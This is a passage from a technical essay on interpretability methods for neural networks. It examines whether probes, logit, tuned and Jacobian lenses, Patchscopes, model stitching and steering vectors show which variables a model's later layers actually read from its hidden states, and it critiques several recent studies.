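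It follows that a variable readable at some late layer was already readable at the input. For example, the pixels of a photograph encode the species of the animal at least as well as any hidden state of the classifier that processes them. We can therefore use the definition to find where a variable disappears, but not where it arises. If readability falls from one layer to the next, the trained layer left the variable in a form that the layers after it could not recover. Imperfect training can obscure even this by making the estimates at the early layers too low.

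Using the trained weights of all the remaining layers is worse, because the score is then the same at every depth. Running those layers on $h_\ell$ gives the network's output whichever layer $\ell$ one starts from, so the score only measures how much that output reveals about $Z$.

For a transformer, the argument requires $h_\ell$ to include the states of all the tokens that the next block uses. A single token's state can gain usable information when an attention head copies it from another token. The layer where this happens shows when the variable arrived at that token, but the network may have computed it much earlier at another token's position.

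Letting the model generate more text widens the class of readers further. Each new token adds another full pass through the layers, with access to the stored states of earlier tokens, so a reader can spread a long calculation over many tokens. With enough tokens, the usable information should approach the mutual information for many variables, and the network's structure would then hardly restrict the reader.

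A small network shows how the definitions differ. Let the input store two numbers $u$ and $v$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $Z$ be whether they differ. Blocks 1 and 3 do unrelated work. The MLP in block 2 computes $|u + v|$ and writes it along its own direction, and the output layer reports the answer. Setting normalisation aside, the readers extract these amounts, where 1 stands for an amount that can come as close to 1 bit as one likes:

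| Reader | State before block 1 | State before block 2 | State before block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer with any weights | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trained next block, then an output layer with any weights | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Next block and output layer, both with any weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All remaining layers with any weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output layer can decode $Z$ once block 2 has computed it, and the trained next block can decode it just before that. If the next block's weights can be chosen freely, it is no better than all the remaining layers at locating $Z$, because any block's MLP could compute an exclusive-or.

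The ordering doesn't always hold when the reader is a single block, though. Putting the trained block in front of a one-block reader makes a two-block reader, which may not belong to the one-block class. A variable that takes several blocks to work out can therefore become readable partway through the network. Pimentel and colleagues saw this with syntax trees, which a single attention head could extract best from BERT's middle layers.

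### Probes that succeed too early

A nonlinear probe trained on an early layer often does well because, as the derivation shows, it carries out a computation that the network hasn't yet done. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a clear case in PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts series such as electricity use. PatchTST cuts a series into segments of 16 values and maps each one to a vector with a linear map plus a constant. Kim and Kim probed these vectors for properties of the segments.

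Whether a segment rises or falls depends on the difference between its last value and its first, which a weighted sum can compute. Linear probes on the initial vectors were 94.9 to 99.9% accurate at this, depending on the dataset. Volatility, the variance of the 16 values, depends on their squares. When segments were sorted into four equal groups by volatility or by either of two similar properties, linear probes identified the right group 27.7 to 54.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After the first block, accuracy on these properties was 26.7 percentage points higher on average, and most of the gain came from the MLP.

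An MLP probe, however, already scored close to its best on the initial vectors, before any nonlinear part of the network had processed the segment. These vectors preserve all 16 values, so the probe could do the squaring itself. Under the definition that counts all the remaining layers, both the initial vectors and the raw data encode volatility.

Kim and Kim chose linear probes because the forecasts come from a linear layer at the end of the network. Linear probes are a sensible way to find where a property becomes available to that layer, but they don't test what the MLPs in between can use, and those MLPs could use volatility in its unsquared form. Kim and Kim also trained a version in which each token held a single value. The MLP's gain nearly vanished, and it returned when each token held two values. A single value has no variance, so an MLP, which processes one token at a time, can't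 compute variance until attention brings in values from other tokens.

*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compares a probe's success at an early layer with a baseline that no network has processed. The paper probes CLIP, a model that matches captions with images, for the spatial relation that a caption describes. At layer 2, an MLP probe scored 0.214 on the paper's scale, but by layer 10 MLP probes no longer had an advantage over linear ones. The same kind of MLP scored 0.218 when trained on an unordered list of the caption's words, so the early score is poor evidence that CLIP had computed the relation. A linear probe on the word list scored 0.359. The MLP on the word list must have been poorly trained, since an MLP of that size can closely imitate a linear probe.

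A nonlinear probe sometimes finds little that a linear probe misses. *Refit the Probe (2026)* trained both kinds of probe on models that had to track a running state, such as how many brackets are still open. At the layers that mattered most, the MLP probe beat the linear probe by at most 0.75 percentage points. In the first layer of Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, the gap on the bracket task was about 6 points, and the encoding became more linear deeper in the network. The network may be unfolding the variable layer by layer, or it may compute the variable only in its later layers.

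Interventions can similarly fail to show which layers contain the information. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network to compare two pairs of inputs. With a linear alignment map, interchange intervention accuracy for the algorithm that compares each pair dropped sharply at the third layer, which suggests that the intermediate results are available only in the earlier layers. With a powerful nonlinear map, accuracy was almost perfect at every layer.

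### Variables kept for later tokens

A narrow definition of downstream has the opposite fault. A head ten blocks later can use a variable that the next block doesn't, and a variable can affect the network's prediction five words later without affecting its prediction at the current token. Testing only the trained next block, or only the output at the same token, would miss an encoding that the network uses.

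Language models might keep such variables for two reasons. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine distinguish "pre-caching", where the model computes something at one token for use at later ones, from "breadcrumbs", where whatever helps predict the next word also happens to help with later words. They showed that a transformer trained on artificial data can learn pre-caching. In ordinary text, breadcrumbs seemed to explain more, especially in small models, but pre-caching became more important as model size increased.

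Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, asked how training produces features that don't help to predict the next token. Training changes the weights along the gradient of the prediction loss, and they split that gradient into three parts. Let $L_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at token $j$. Let $L_j^{\text{cut}}$ be the same loss when training treats the hidden state at token $i$ and some chosen layer as a constant, so that no signal flows back through it. Then

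$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{cut}}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j > i} \big(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{cut}}\big)}_{\text{pre-cached}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \nabla L_j^{\text{cut}}}_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from the prediction at token $i$. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use the state at token $i$. The shared part does not pass through that state but still affects it, because a transformer uses the same weights at every token, so what it learns for one position also operates at others.

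To attribute a feature to these parts, Rofin and colleagues trained a model and used linear probes to find the feature's direction, then trained it again from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order. At every step of the second run, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the feature towards its final value, and added up the results.

In one of Rofin and colleagues' artificial tasks, the model sees ten random tokens, then ten drawn from whichever tokens most often came right after an "A". A natural solution is for the first layer to mark each token that follows an "A" and for the second layer, at later tokens, to look for the marks. The marks don't help predict the first ten tokens, which are random, so they are useful only later. Models trained normally got the first answer right 99% of the time. Blocking all training signals from later predictions to earlier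 states lowered accuracy to 76%.

They also returned to the board game Othello, where the model predicts legal moves. On a given board, some squares affect which moves are legal and others don't. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each part of the gradient contributed to the model's representation of each kind of square.

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that don't |
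|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Probes recovered the irrelevant squares less well than the relevant ones, but better than chance. The direct part contributed nothing detectable to the irrelevant squares, and the shared part apparently contributed the most. So the model seems to compute these squares largely because the same weights are useful on other boards. The results come from one training run and 16 central squares.

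The shared part is a problem for every definition of "downstream". A variable that arises this way may be readable at a token where no later component uses it, so finding a component that could read the variable doesn't show that the network kept it for that component.

In a small language model trained on children's stories, blocking the signals from later tokens raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well with or without those signals. The feature that depended most on pre-caching was a token's position in the story. Grammatical information seems to emerge from predicting the next word, while information about the larger structure of a text needs later tokens that use it.

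Retraining a large model would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues removed one feature at a time from a finished model's hidden state. They used 14,565 features that a sparse autoencoder had found at layer 15, and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one:

$$Q = \frac{\text{total change in the predictions after the next one}}{\text{change in the next prediction}}$$

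$Q$ ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. The feature with the highest value responds to class and method definitions in computer code, and almost none of its effect is on the prediction at the same token. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes. However, a very high $Q$ can come from a tiny denominator, and the method assumes a model that already fits its data perfectly, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact values.

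Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict words up to five positions beyond the next one. The maps relied less on features with a high $Q$, the opposite of what one might expect. Rofin and colleagues take this result as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. A probe that predicts a later word from a hidden state therefore doesn't show that the network uses anything in that state when it processes a later token.

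All of these features are directions, found by linear probes or a sparse autoencoder. We do not yet know how often models keep a ring or another nonlinear encoding for a later token, although the architecture allows an attention head to copy one forward.

### Any single later component

Counting any single later component as a reader partly avoids both faults. A head in block 14 can count as a reader of something written in block 4, at the same token or a later one. Because the test doesn't let components work in sequence, a variable that takes a long calculation to get from the input doesn't count as encoded in it.

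Some variables still count as encoded before the network computes them, because a single trained component can compute them from what is already in the state. In the three-block example, the trained MLP of block 2 would also extract the exclusive-or from the state before block 1, since that state already contains $u$ and $v$. The test with the frozen next block located the variable more precisely, but it missed any use of the variable by blocks further on.

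The main problem with testing all the remaining layers is the number of components that could read the variable. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, so 105 components remain after block 4: 96 heads, 8 MLPs and the output layer. If each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about five would pass for a variable that none of them reads. An experimenter can choose the best component on one set of inputs and test it on another, and should run the same search on made-up labels. If the weights can be chosen freely, far fewer tests are needed, because all the heads have the same architecture and so do all the MLPs. But then the test provides little evidence about the trained network.

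A test that uses a distant component also has to specify what input that component gets. A head in block 14 normally receives the state from block 4 plus everything the blocks in between have added. Giving it the block 4 state alone is a kind of input it never received in training. Its normal input avoids that problem, but an intermediate block may already have rewritten the variable in another form.

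The definition misses any variable that the network can decode only by using several components together, because it tests each component separately. A syntax tree would be one such variable if different BERT heads handle different parts of it, a possibility that Pimentel and colleagues raise. A variable stored purely as a vector's length may need a head and then an MLP to decode it, and an onion encoding may need several removals in a row.

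Allowing pairs of components would catch some of them, but 105 components form 5,460 pairs, and the number of larger groups is far greater. It would probably be more practical to add trained blocks to the reader one at a time and record how many it needs to extract the variable. A variable that needs only one block is much easier to extract than one that needs eight. Each added block also makes the reader more like the whole remaining network, which gives the same result at every layer.

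## Decoding hidden states with the model's own layers

Running all the remaining layers on a hidden state gives the model's usual output, whichever layer the state comes from. To find out what a state in the middle of a language model contains, researchers therefore skip the later layers, replace them with something simpler, or run them on a different text. Most of these methods still use some of the model's trained weights, so they come closer than other common methods to testing whether later layers can read the state. They often find nothing in the early and middle layers, but this may be because the method misses what the state contains.

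### Skipping to the output layer

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the simplest method, the logit lens, in 2020. It starts from the state $h_\ell$ of one token at layer $\ell$. If $F_m$ is the vector that block $m$ adds to the state, the model's own prediction is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_\ell + \textstyle\sum_{m \ge \ell} F_m\big)\Big)$$

and the logit lens drops the sum:

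$$p_{\text{lens}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers usually look at the few most likely ones. The method fits no parameters. It applies the frozen output layer to the hidden state, and the output chosen in advance is the probability of a word, so it tests the frozen version of the criterion. This use of the output layer is odd because the layer normally receives the state only after many more blocks have added to it.

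The logit lens works as well as it does because each block adds to the state without overwriting it, so a vector that the output layer scores as "Paris" usually survives to the end. In GPT-2, the predictions at successive layers converge fairly steadily on the final one. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, though. In principle, a network could rotate its states at an early layer, compute in the rotated coordinates and rotate them back before the output layer. It would lose no information and make the same predictions, but the logit lens would produce nonsense at every layer in between.

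Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens does badly on several models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was biased toward some words regardless of the text. To measure this bias, they averaged the lens's predictions over many tokens and compared this average with that of the model's final predictions. The two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differed by 0.0068 bits.

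Treating the missing sum as zero produces a bias like this. Suppose the later blocks lower a rare word's score by 5 on average. The lens omits this reduction, so in every text it multiplies the word's odds relative to other words by about 148 ($e^5$). The error comes from a missing constant and is not evidence about what the state encodes.

### Fitting a correction for each layer

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues puts a trained affine map (a matrix and a constant vector) in front of the same output layer:

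$$p_{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ corrects the bias by approximating what the later blocks add on average. The matrix $A_\ell$ changes the coordinates, which helps because the variances and correlations of the hidden state drift with depth. Some layers also have a few coordinates with very large variance that other layers lack. In Pythia 12B, two such coordinates appear at layer 4.

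Belrose and colleagues trained one map per layer and kept the rest of the model frozen. The loss was the average mismatch between the model's final prediction $p$ and the lens's prediction:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{tuned}})\big]$$

They started each map at the identity, so the lens began as the logit lens, and trained it for 250 steps. Because the training target is the model's own output rather than outside labels, training doesn't reward the map for extracting information that the model itself never computed. This is the adapter version of the criterion, with the map $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ as the input adapter, the output layer as the frozen reader, and no output adapter.

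The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every model tested. A map trained at one layer usually worked at nearby layers too. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also transferred to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On a set of conversations, the transferred maps did as well as maps trained directly on Vicuna, and on general text they were at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output. So the maps seem to capture something stable about how the model lays out its states, not just quirks of the training sample.

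Belrose and colleagues added two causal checks of whether the lens relies on directions that the model also uses. First, they found the directions in the hidden state whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed them while running the model. These directions tended to matter disproportionately to the model's output too. Second, they tested whether changing the hidden state shifts the lens's and the model's outputs in the same way. For example, an edit that doubles the lens's probability for "dog" should also raise the model's. They conclude that the lens relies on features similar to those the model uses. These checks give stronger evidence than most probes do, but they cover only features that affect the lens's output.

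The training loss also rewards the lens for predicting the final output from any clue in the state, including clues that the model hasn't yet turned into an answer. A lens that has learned which answers usually follow which clues will output an answer before the model has reached it. This is harmless for forecasting the output, but it misleads anyone trying to find out what the state holds at that depth.

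### Averaging the effect of the later layers

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute the linear map instead of fitting it. They run the model on a text and ask how a tiny change to one token's state at layer $\ell$ would move the final states of that token and of every later token. For tiny changes, the effect is linear, and the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, describes it. They average these matrices over token positions and a thousand texts:

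$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right] \quad \text{over texts, tokens } t \text{ and later-or-equal tokens } t'$$

To read a state, they replace all the later blocks with this one matrix and then apply the model's output layer:

$$p_{J} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The Jacobian lens multiplies a hidden state by $J_\ell$, a Jacobian averaged over many contexts, and then applies the model's frozen output layer. It ranks words by how strongly the state disposes the model to say them, now or later. The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that text happens to require. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity gives the logit lens. The tuned lens also puts a linear adapter before the output layer, but here the trained layers completely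 determine the adapter, so it can't learn shortcuts from a target. Because the average includes later tokens, the Jacobian lens also covers the widest definition of "downstream", though only in a linear approximation.

Which of the three lenses is most accurate depends on whether the variable is the next token or an intermediate step that the model works out but never writes. In one prompt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out "Mars" to reach "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, and the logit lens showed meaningless fragments until 58%. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps and counted how often each lens ranked the correct step near the top. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets and the tuned lens did worst.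 For predicting the next token, the order was nearly reversed, with the tuned lens best at every depth and the Jacobian lens worst through most of the network.

The same comparison shows that the tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens in early layers comes almost entirely from its constant vector. In roughly the first third of the network, its trained matrix was effectively the identity, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed the vector, its predictions became nearly identical to those of the logit lens. Because the vector is the same for every input, this improvement is not evidence about the individual state.

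### Changing what the lens reads

Most of the evidence in the paper comes from interventions. Each word $w$ has a vector $v_w$ at each layer, the corresponding row of $U J_\ell$. To exchange one concept for another, the experimenters put two such vectors into a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, measure how much of each the state contains, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of the state alone:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

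Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. If the vectors are perpendicular with length 1, a state with 3 units along the first and 0.5 along the second ends up with 0.5 along the first and 3 along the second.

One of the prompts asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks highly in the lens at middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the answer that fits the new concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This result would be trivial if the vector for "spider" already contained a little of the answer "8", so they also tried swapping the answers directly. Swapping the concept took effect earlier in the network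 than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model uses the concept before it has the answer.

A second experiment tested whether different later computations use the same vector. The experimenters replaced the vector for "France" with the one for "China" while the model processed prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered with China's. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected in the unmodified state, especially small numbers. The model may compute with small numbers in some other format, or the vectors for number words may not match the directions it uses.

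These vectors account for little of the state. For each intermediate concept, Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation by averaging hidden states over many prompts that imply it. They then split that representation into a part made from at most 25 of the lens's word vectors and a remainder. The word-vector part typically explained 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, about as often as swapping the lens vectors themselves. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when they also held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values. So the later layers depend mostly on the small part that the lens can read. Judging a decoder by how much of the state it explains would miss this.

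There is also some direct evidence about individual components that read the hidden state. The experimenters passed single directions through the next block's MLP and measured the length of the output. In the middle layers, the MLP amplified the lens's word vectors roughly ten times as much as random directions, but it amplified the directions written by the previous block's neurons no more than random ones. An MLP does not normally receive a single direction as input, so the ratio is only a rough measure. Still, it shows that one frozen component responds strongly to directions that Gurnee and colleagues had found from the combined effect of all the later layers.

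### A used variable that the lens misses

Gurnee and colleagues also report a failure of the lens that is more informative about the criterion than most successes. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages whose lines were roughly equal in width. It broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some estimate of how many characters the line contains, but number words were almost completely absent from the lens. Swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how wide the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed an answer of 46 to 65.

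The later layers evidently read the width in both cases, since the line break depends on it. In the first case, the width is in a format that the lens can't translate into words, so a test that used only this lens would wrongly count it as absent.

When the model read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens regardless of the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the famous author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still wrote fluent Spanish when its task was to continue the passage. The lens had found a variable that only some later computations use, although all of them had access to the same state.

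Averaging creates a further gap, which the ring shows exactly. Let the state be $(a, b, c)$, with the ring in the first two coordinates and $c = 0$. Suppose the next MLP adds $|a| + |b|$ to $c$, the output layer uses $c$ as the score for "yes", and there is no normalisation. The MLP reads the ring without error. The derivative of the final $c$ with respect to the state is

$$\left(\mathrm{sign}(a),\ \mathrm{sign}(b),\ 1\right)$$

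On a circle, $\mathrm{sign}(a)$ is $+1$ half the time and $-1$ the other half, so it averages to zero, and so does $\mathrm{sign}(b)$. The coordinates $a$ and $b$ pass through unchanged, so $J$ is the identity. The Jacobian lens therefore reads $c$ as it was before the MLP ran and, like the logit lens, gives "yes" a score of 0 for every point on both circles. A Jacobian for a single input would give the right score. Where $a$ and $b$ are both positive, for example, it gives $a + b$, which is what the MLP computes.

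The tuned lens would hardly do better. Its map is affine, so its only nonlinear steps are the final normalisation and the softmax. These can extract a little information about length but can't replace the MLP. All three lenses fail on a ring, but the ring still passes the frozen version of the criterion.

### Running the remaining layers on another text

Another way to include the skipped layers is to patch the state into a prompt template, which changes the text around it, and let the model itself decode the state. Gurnee and colleagues list this approach, called Patchscopes, among the more expressive alternatives to their lens.

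The experimenter runs the model on a first text and saves the state $h$ of one token at layer $\ell$. They then run the model on a second text, written to make it describe or repeat a placeholder, and at some layer $\ell^*$ they overwrite the placeholder's state:

$$h^{*}_{\text{placeholder},\,\ell^{*}} \leftarrow f(h)$$

The function $f$ is the identity or a simple map. The second text could repeat things, as in "cat → cat; 12 → 12; hello → hello; x →", with the saved state replacing the state of the "x". The remaining layers then run as usual, and the model continues the text. If it continues with "Paris", its trained layers have decoded "Paris" from the saved state. With a second text that prompts for a description of "x", the model would produce a phrase instead of a word.

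The method is the same as the logit lens when $\ell^*$ is the last layer, the placeholder is the last token and $f$ is the identity. With an earlier $\ell^*$, more trained layers process the state, and their attention heads can carry its contents to later tokens. The method tests the frozen version with the widest kind of reader when $f$ is the identity, and the adapter version when $f$ is fitted. Unlike the lenses, it can decode a ring, because an MLP at the placeholder's position can convert the ring into a single direction, which later blocks can turn into a word.

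The extra layers also bring back the problem with long readers. If the saved state holds only the description "the animal that spins webs", the layers that run on the second text can work out "spider" themselves, and the model will write "spider" whether or not it had worked that out on the first text. One check is to repeat the procedure with states from much earlier layers of the first run. If it works just as well on those, the second run is probably working out the answer.

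The second text also affects the description. The weights are frozen, but the experimenter chooses the task the model performs on the placeholder, and a question about animals will tend to produce an animal as the answer. Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods that produce free text carry an extra risk of descriptions with no basis in the state. Inserting unrelated states and counting how often the model gives the same description would measure that risk.

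The model may also fail to read an inserted state only because the state is in the wrong format for that depth. Layer 5, for example, never receives states from layer 20 in normal use. Inserting the state at the depth it came from largely avoids this problem. Before counting a failure against an encoding, an experimenter should show that the same second text works for a state that certainly contains the variable.

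### Readers from outside the network

Model stitching decodes one network's hidden states with the later layers of a second network. Belrose and colleagues trace the idea to Lenc and Vedaldi, who in 2015 used an affine map to join the lower layers of one frozen network to the upper layers of another. Later work found that an affine map is enough to join independently trained networks with very little loss of performance. Belrose and colleagues regard the tuned lens as a stitch within a single model, from a middle layer directly to the output layer.

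The upper layers in a stitched model belong to the second network, so a successful stitch doesn't show that the first network reads its own state. But if both networks have the same architecture, those layers are one possible setting of the first network's weights, and success is evidence for something close to the architecture version, with an affine adapter added. Stitching is usually scored by task performance, so this evidence would be about the state as a whole. Testing a particular variable would require measuring whether the second network's output tracks it. With an earlier join, the second network can do more of the task itself.

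Trained activation decoders depart further from the network's own operations. Gurnee and colleagues mention two kinds: a model trained with supervision to answer questions about an activation vector, and an autoencoder that describes the vector in words and then must rebuild it from that description. Both can express phrases and relations between concepts, whereas the three lenses only rank single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. The trained decoders require much more compute, and they share the risk of confabulation.

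Neither kind of decoder tests any of the three versions, because training sets the decoder's weights. Even a decoder that began as a copy of the model would no longer match the model's own layers after the first update. Rebuilding the vector from the description checks that the description contains information about the vector, but the later layers may not use that information. These decoders need the same precautions as any flexible probe, including tests on made-up labels. They are good for producing hypotheses, such as "this state represents the idea that the search results are fake", which researchers can test by changing the state and running the frozen layers.

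### Vectors that steer where lenses fail

The function vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable* look at first like evidence that lenses, and perhaps decoders in general, miss much of what later layers use. The study covered twelve simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To get a vector for a task, the study's author averaged the state of the final prompt token over prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over prompts without any:

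$$\mathrm{FV} = \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{with examples}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{without}}], \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{FV}$$

The author added the vector to prompts without examples, with a suitable strength $\alpha$, and compared the steered model's accuracy with that of the logit lens. The lens counted as correct if the right token was among its ten most likely at some layer. A method worked if its accuracy exceeded 10%, and both methods worked in 58 of the 72 combinations of model and task. In ten others, only steering worked. In one of these, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B named the right capital 88% of the time with a vector added at layer 4, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

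Part of this gap is that the two methods test for different variables. The lens tested for the answer in runs without the function vector, and in some of those runs the model may never have worked the answer out. The vector appears to carry an instruction instead. When the author applied the output layer directly to the vectors, it produced incoherent lists of words, even for tasks where steering was over 90% accurate. A vector that encodes "give the capital" need not decode to "Paris", so checking it for the answer tests for a variable it doesn't encode.

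In Mistral's instruction-tuned model, adding the vector for an object's colour raised the lens's accuracy in later layers from 1.2% to 91.8%. The lens had failed before because the answer was missing from the hidden states.

In Llama and Gemma, the lens barely improved after steering, which the study interprets as a sign of a hidden channel. Differences in how steering and the lens were scored may explain much of this result. After the last block, the logit lens is the model's own output computation, so it should detect any word the model is about to write. Yet the lens found the capital in at most 7.8% of the steered runs at any layer. Steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens is scored only on the token right after the prompt. If the model first writes a quotation mark or "the city of", steering succeeds and the lens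 fails at every layer, including the last. A mismatch over whether the expected token begins with a space would have the same effect. I would want both methods scored on the same token before concluding anything about hidden channels.

The study's second lens, which the author calls a tuned lens, was weaker than its name suggests. It multiplies each coordinate by its own factor and adds a constant, and the author trained it to match the final hidden state, not the final prediction. Such a map can't rotate the coordinates, so it couldn't rule out a rotated coordinate frame, one of the explanations it was meant to test. Thirteen of fourteen gaps remained after this correction, though one table in the paper counts ten gaps and another counts fourteen. The full tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues might have closed more of them.

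The follow-up's MLP probe had 1,024 hidden units and its own trained output weights, and the author tested it on inputs that it hadn't seen in training. To count, it had to beat its shuffled-label control by at least 5 percentage points, which it did in these five cases:

| Model and task | Logit lens | MLP probe | Probe minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capital | 5.6% | 39.6% | 27 points |
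| Llama base, category of a thing | 2.3% | 44.1% | 26 points |
| Llama instruct, first letter | 4.7% | 49.3% | 18 points |
| Gemma instruct, first letter | 8.1% | 91.2% | 57 points |
| Mistral instruct, capital | 5.6% | 11.8% | 11 points |

The probe for an object's colour reached 82 to 88% in every model, but the control probes reached 88 to 99%, because there are so few colour words that ten guesses cover most of them. Without the control, the study would have reported six encodings that the probe results did not support.

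The paper describes the five successes as nonlinear encodings. As with the probe gap, the comparison doesn't establish this, since nobody trained a full linear map on the same states. At least one of the five cases is also doubtful because the paper elsewhere reports a steering accuracy of 8.5% for categories in the Llama base model, which is below its own threshold, so it isn't clear that there was a gap to explain. The strongest case is the first letter in Gemma, where the probe succeeded at layer 38 of 42. The probe resembles a single MLP with free weights followed by a free output layer, so its success is reasonable evidence for the architecture version near the end of that network. Running Gemma's own last four blocks would help show whether they read the letter in this form.

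None of the three decoders could read the other five cases. The study covered only some ways of reading a state, as its author acknowledges, and a larger MLP or an attention-based probe might find more. I also doubt that a probe trained on this amount of data could settle the question for capitals. Each capital is usually the answer for only one country, so the probe has to predict words it has rarely or never seen as answers, while the model's own output layer already has a direction for each of them.

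### When a failed readout counts against an encoding

Failure to decode something from a hidden state is evidence against a real encoding only to the extent that the readout includes the component that would use it. After the last block, only the output layer remains, and the logit lens applies that same layer. If "Paris" doesn't show up in the lens's output there, the state isn't about to produce "Paris", whatever a probe can extract from it. One block earlier, attention heads and an MLP can still act on the state, so the same failure shows only that the output layer can't read "Paris" without that processing. At layer 10 of 32, where many more blocks follow, a failure shows very little.

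A lens failure in the middle layers can still refute narrower claims. If block 10 writes an answer directly into the output layer's own directions, the logit lens should find the answer right after block 10, subject to the constant bias. A failed tuned lens counts against the slightly broader claim that an affine change of coordinates makes the answer readable to the output layer. If the Jacobian lens fails, the state doesn't push the model towards a word consistently across contexts. These claims all concern linear encodings of variables with names in the vocabulary. A lens failure doesn't count against a ring, because an MLP reads the ring and every lens replaces the MLPs with a linear map or removes them.

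The Jacobian lens produces little interpretable output in about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model has no reportable content at that depth or represents it in a geometry that the average Jacobian can't capture. Failing to decode a proposed encoding from these layers therefore shouldn't change our confidence that it is real.

For a claimed nonlinear encoding, the natural remedy is to put the skipped layers back. Belrose and colleagues discuss a variant of the logit lens that keeps the model's last block:

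$$p_{\text{ext}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell))\big)$$

where $F_L(h_\ell)$ is what the last block would add if it received $h_\ell$ directly. Its trained MLP now takes part, so a ring that this MLP unfolds would become visible. The variant was devised for GPT-Neo, where it only partly worked, and the last block is an arbitrary choice for a state from the middle of the network. The block that comes next in the model is a better one, since it normally receives that state. The experimenter can run it with its real inputs and apply a lens only to what its heads and MLP write. If the variable appears there and didn't appear in the state before, that block has made it readable. If it doesn't appear, the experimenter can add further trained blocks one at a time.

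## How later layers use circular, helical and other curved encodings

For a few curved encodings, researchers have looked beyond whole blocks for the particular heads or neurons that read them. Most of this work concerns numbers and dates, which language models tend to place on circles and spirals. Some trained components use the curve, but for weekdays, the best-known case, the later layers seem to use the circle in a simpler way than its shape suggests.

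### In what sense a circle is linear

On the circle of days, day $k$ has the angle $\alpha = 2\pi k/7$ and the coordinates $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$. A linear reader can recover both coordinates and copy, rotate or rescale the circle, but it can't compute $\alpha$ itself.

This is why Olah can treat such circles as linear while Lee and co-authors count them as counterexamples. Engels, Michaud and colleagues accept both descriptions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). Each of their circles is linear in that it lies in a small linear subspace, and nonlinear in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

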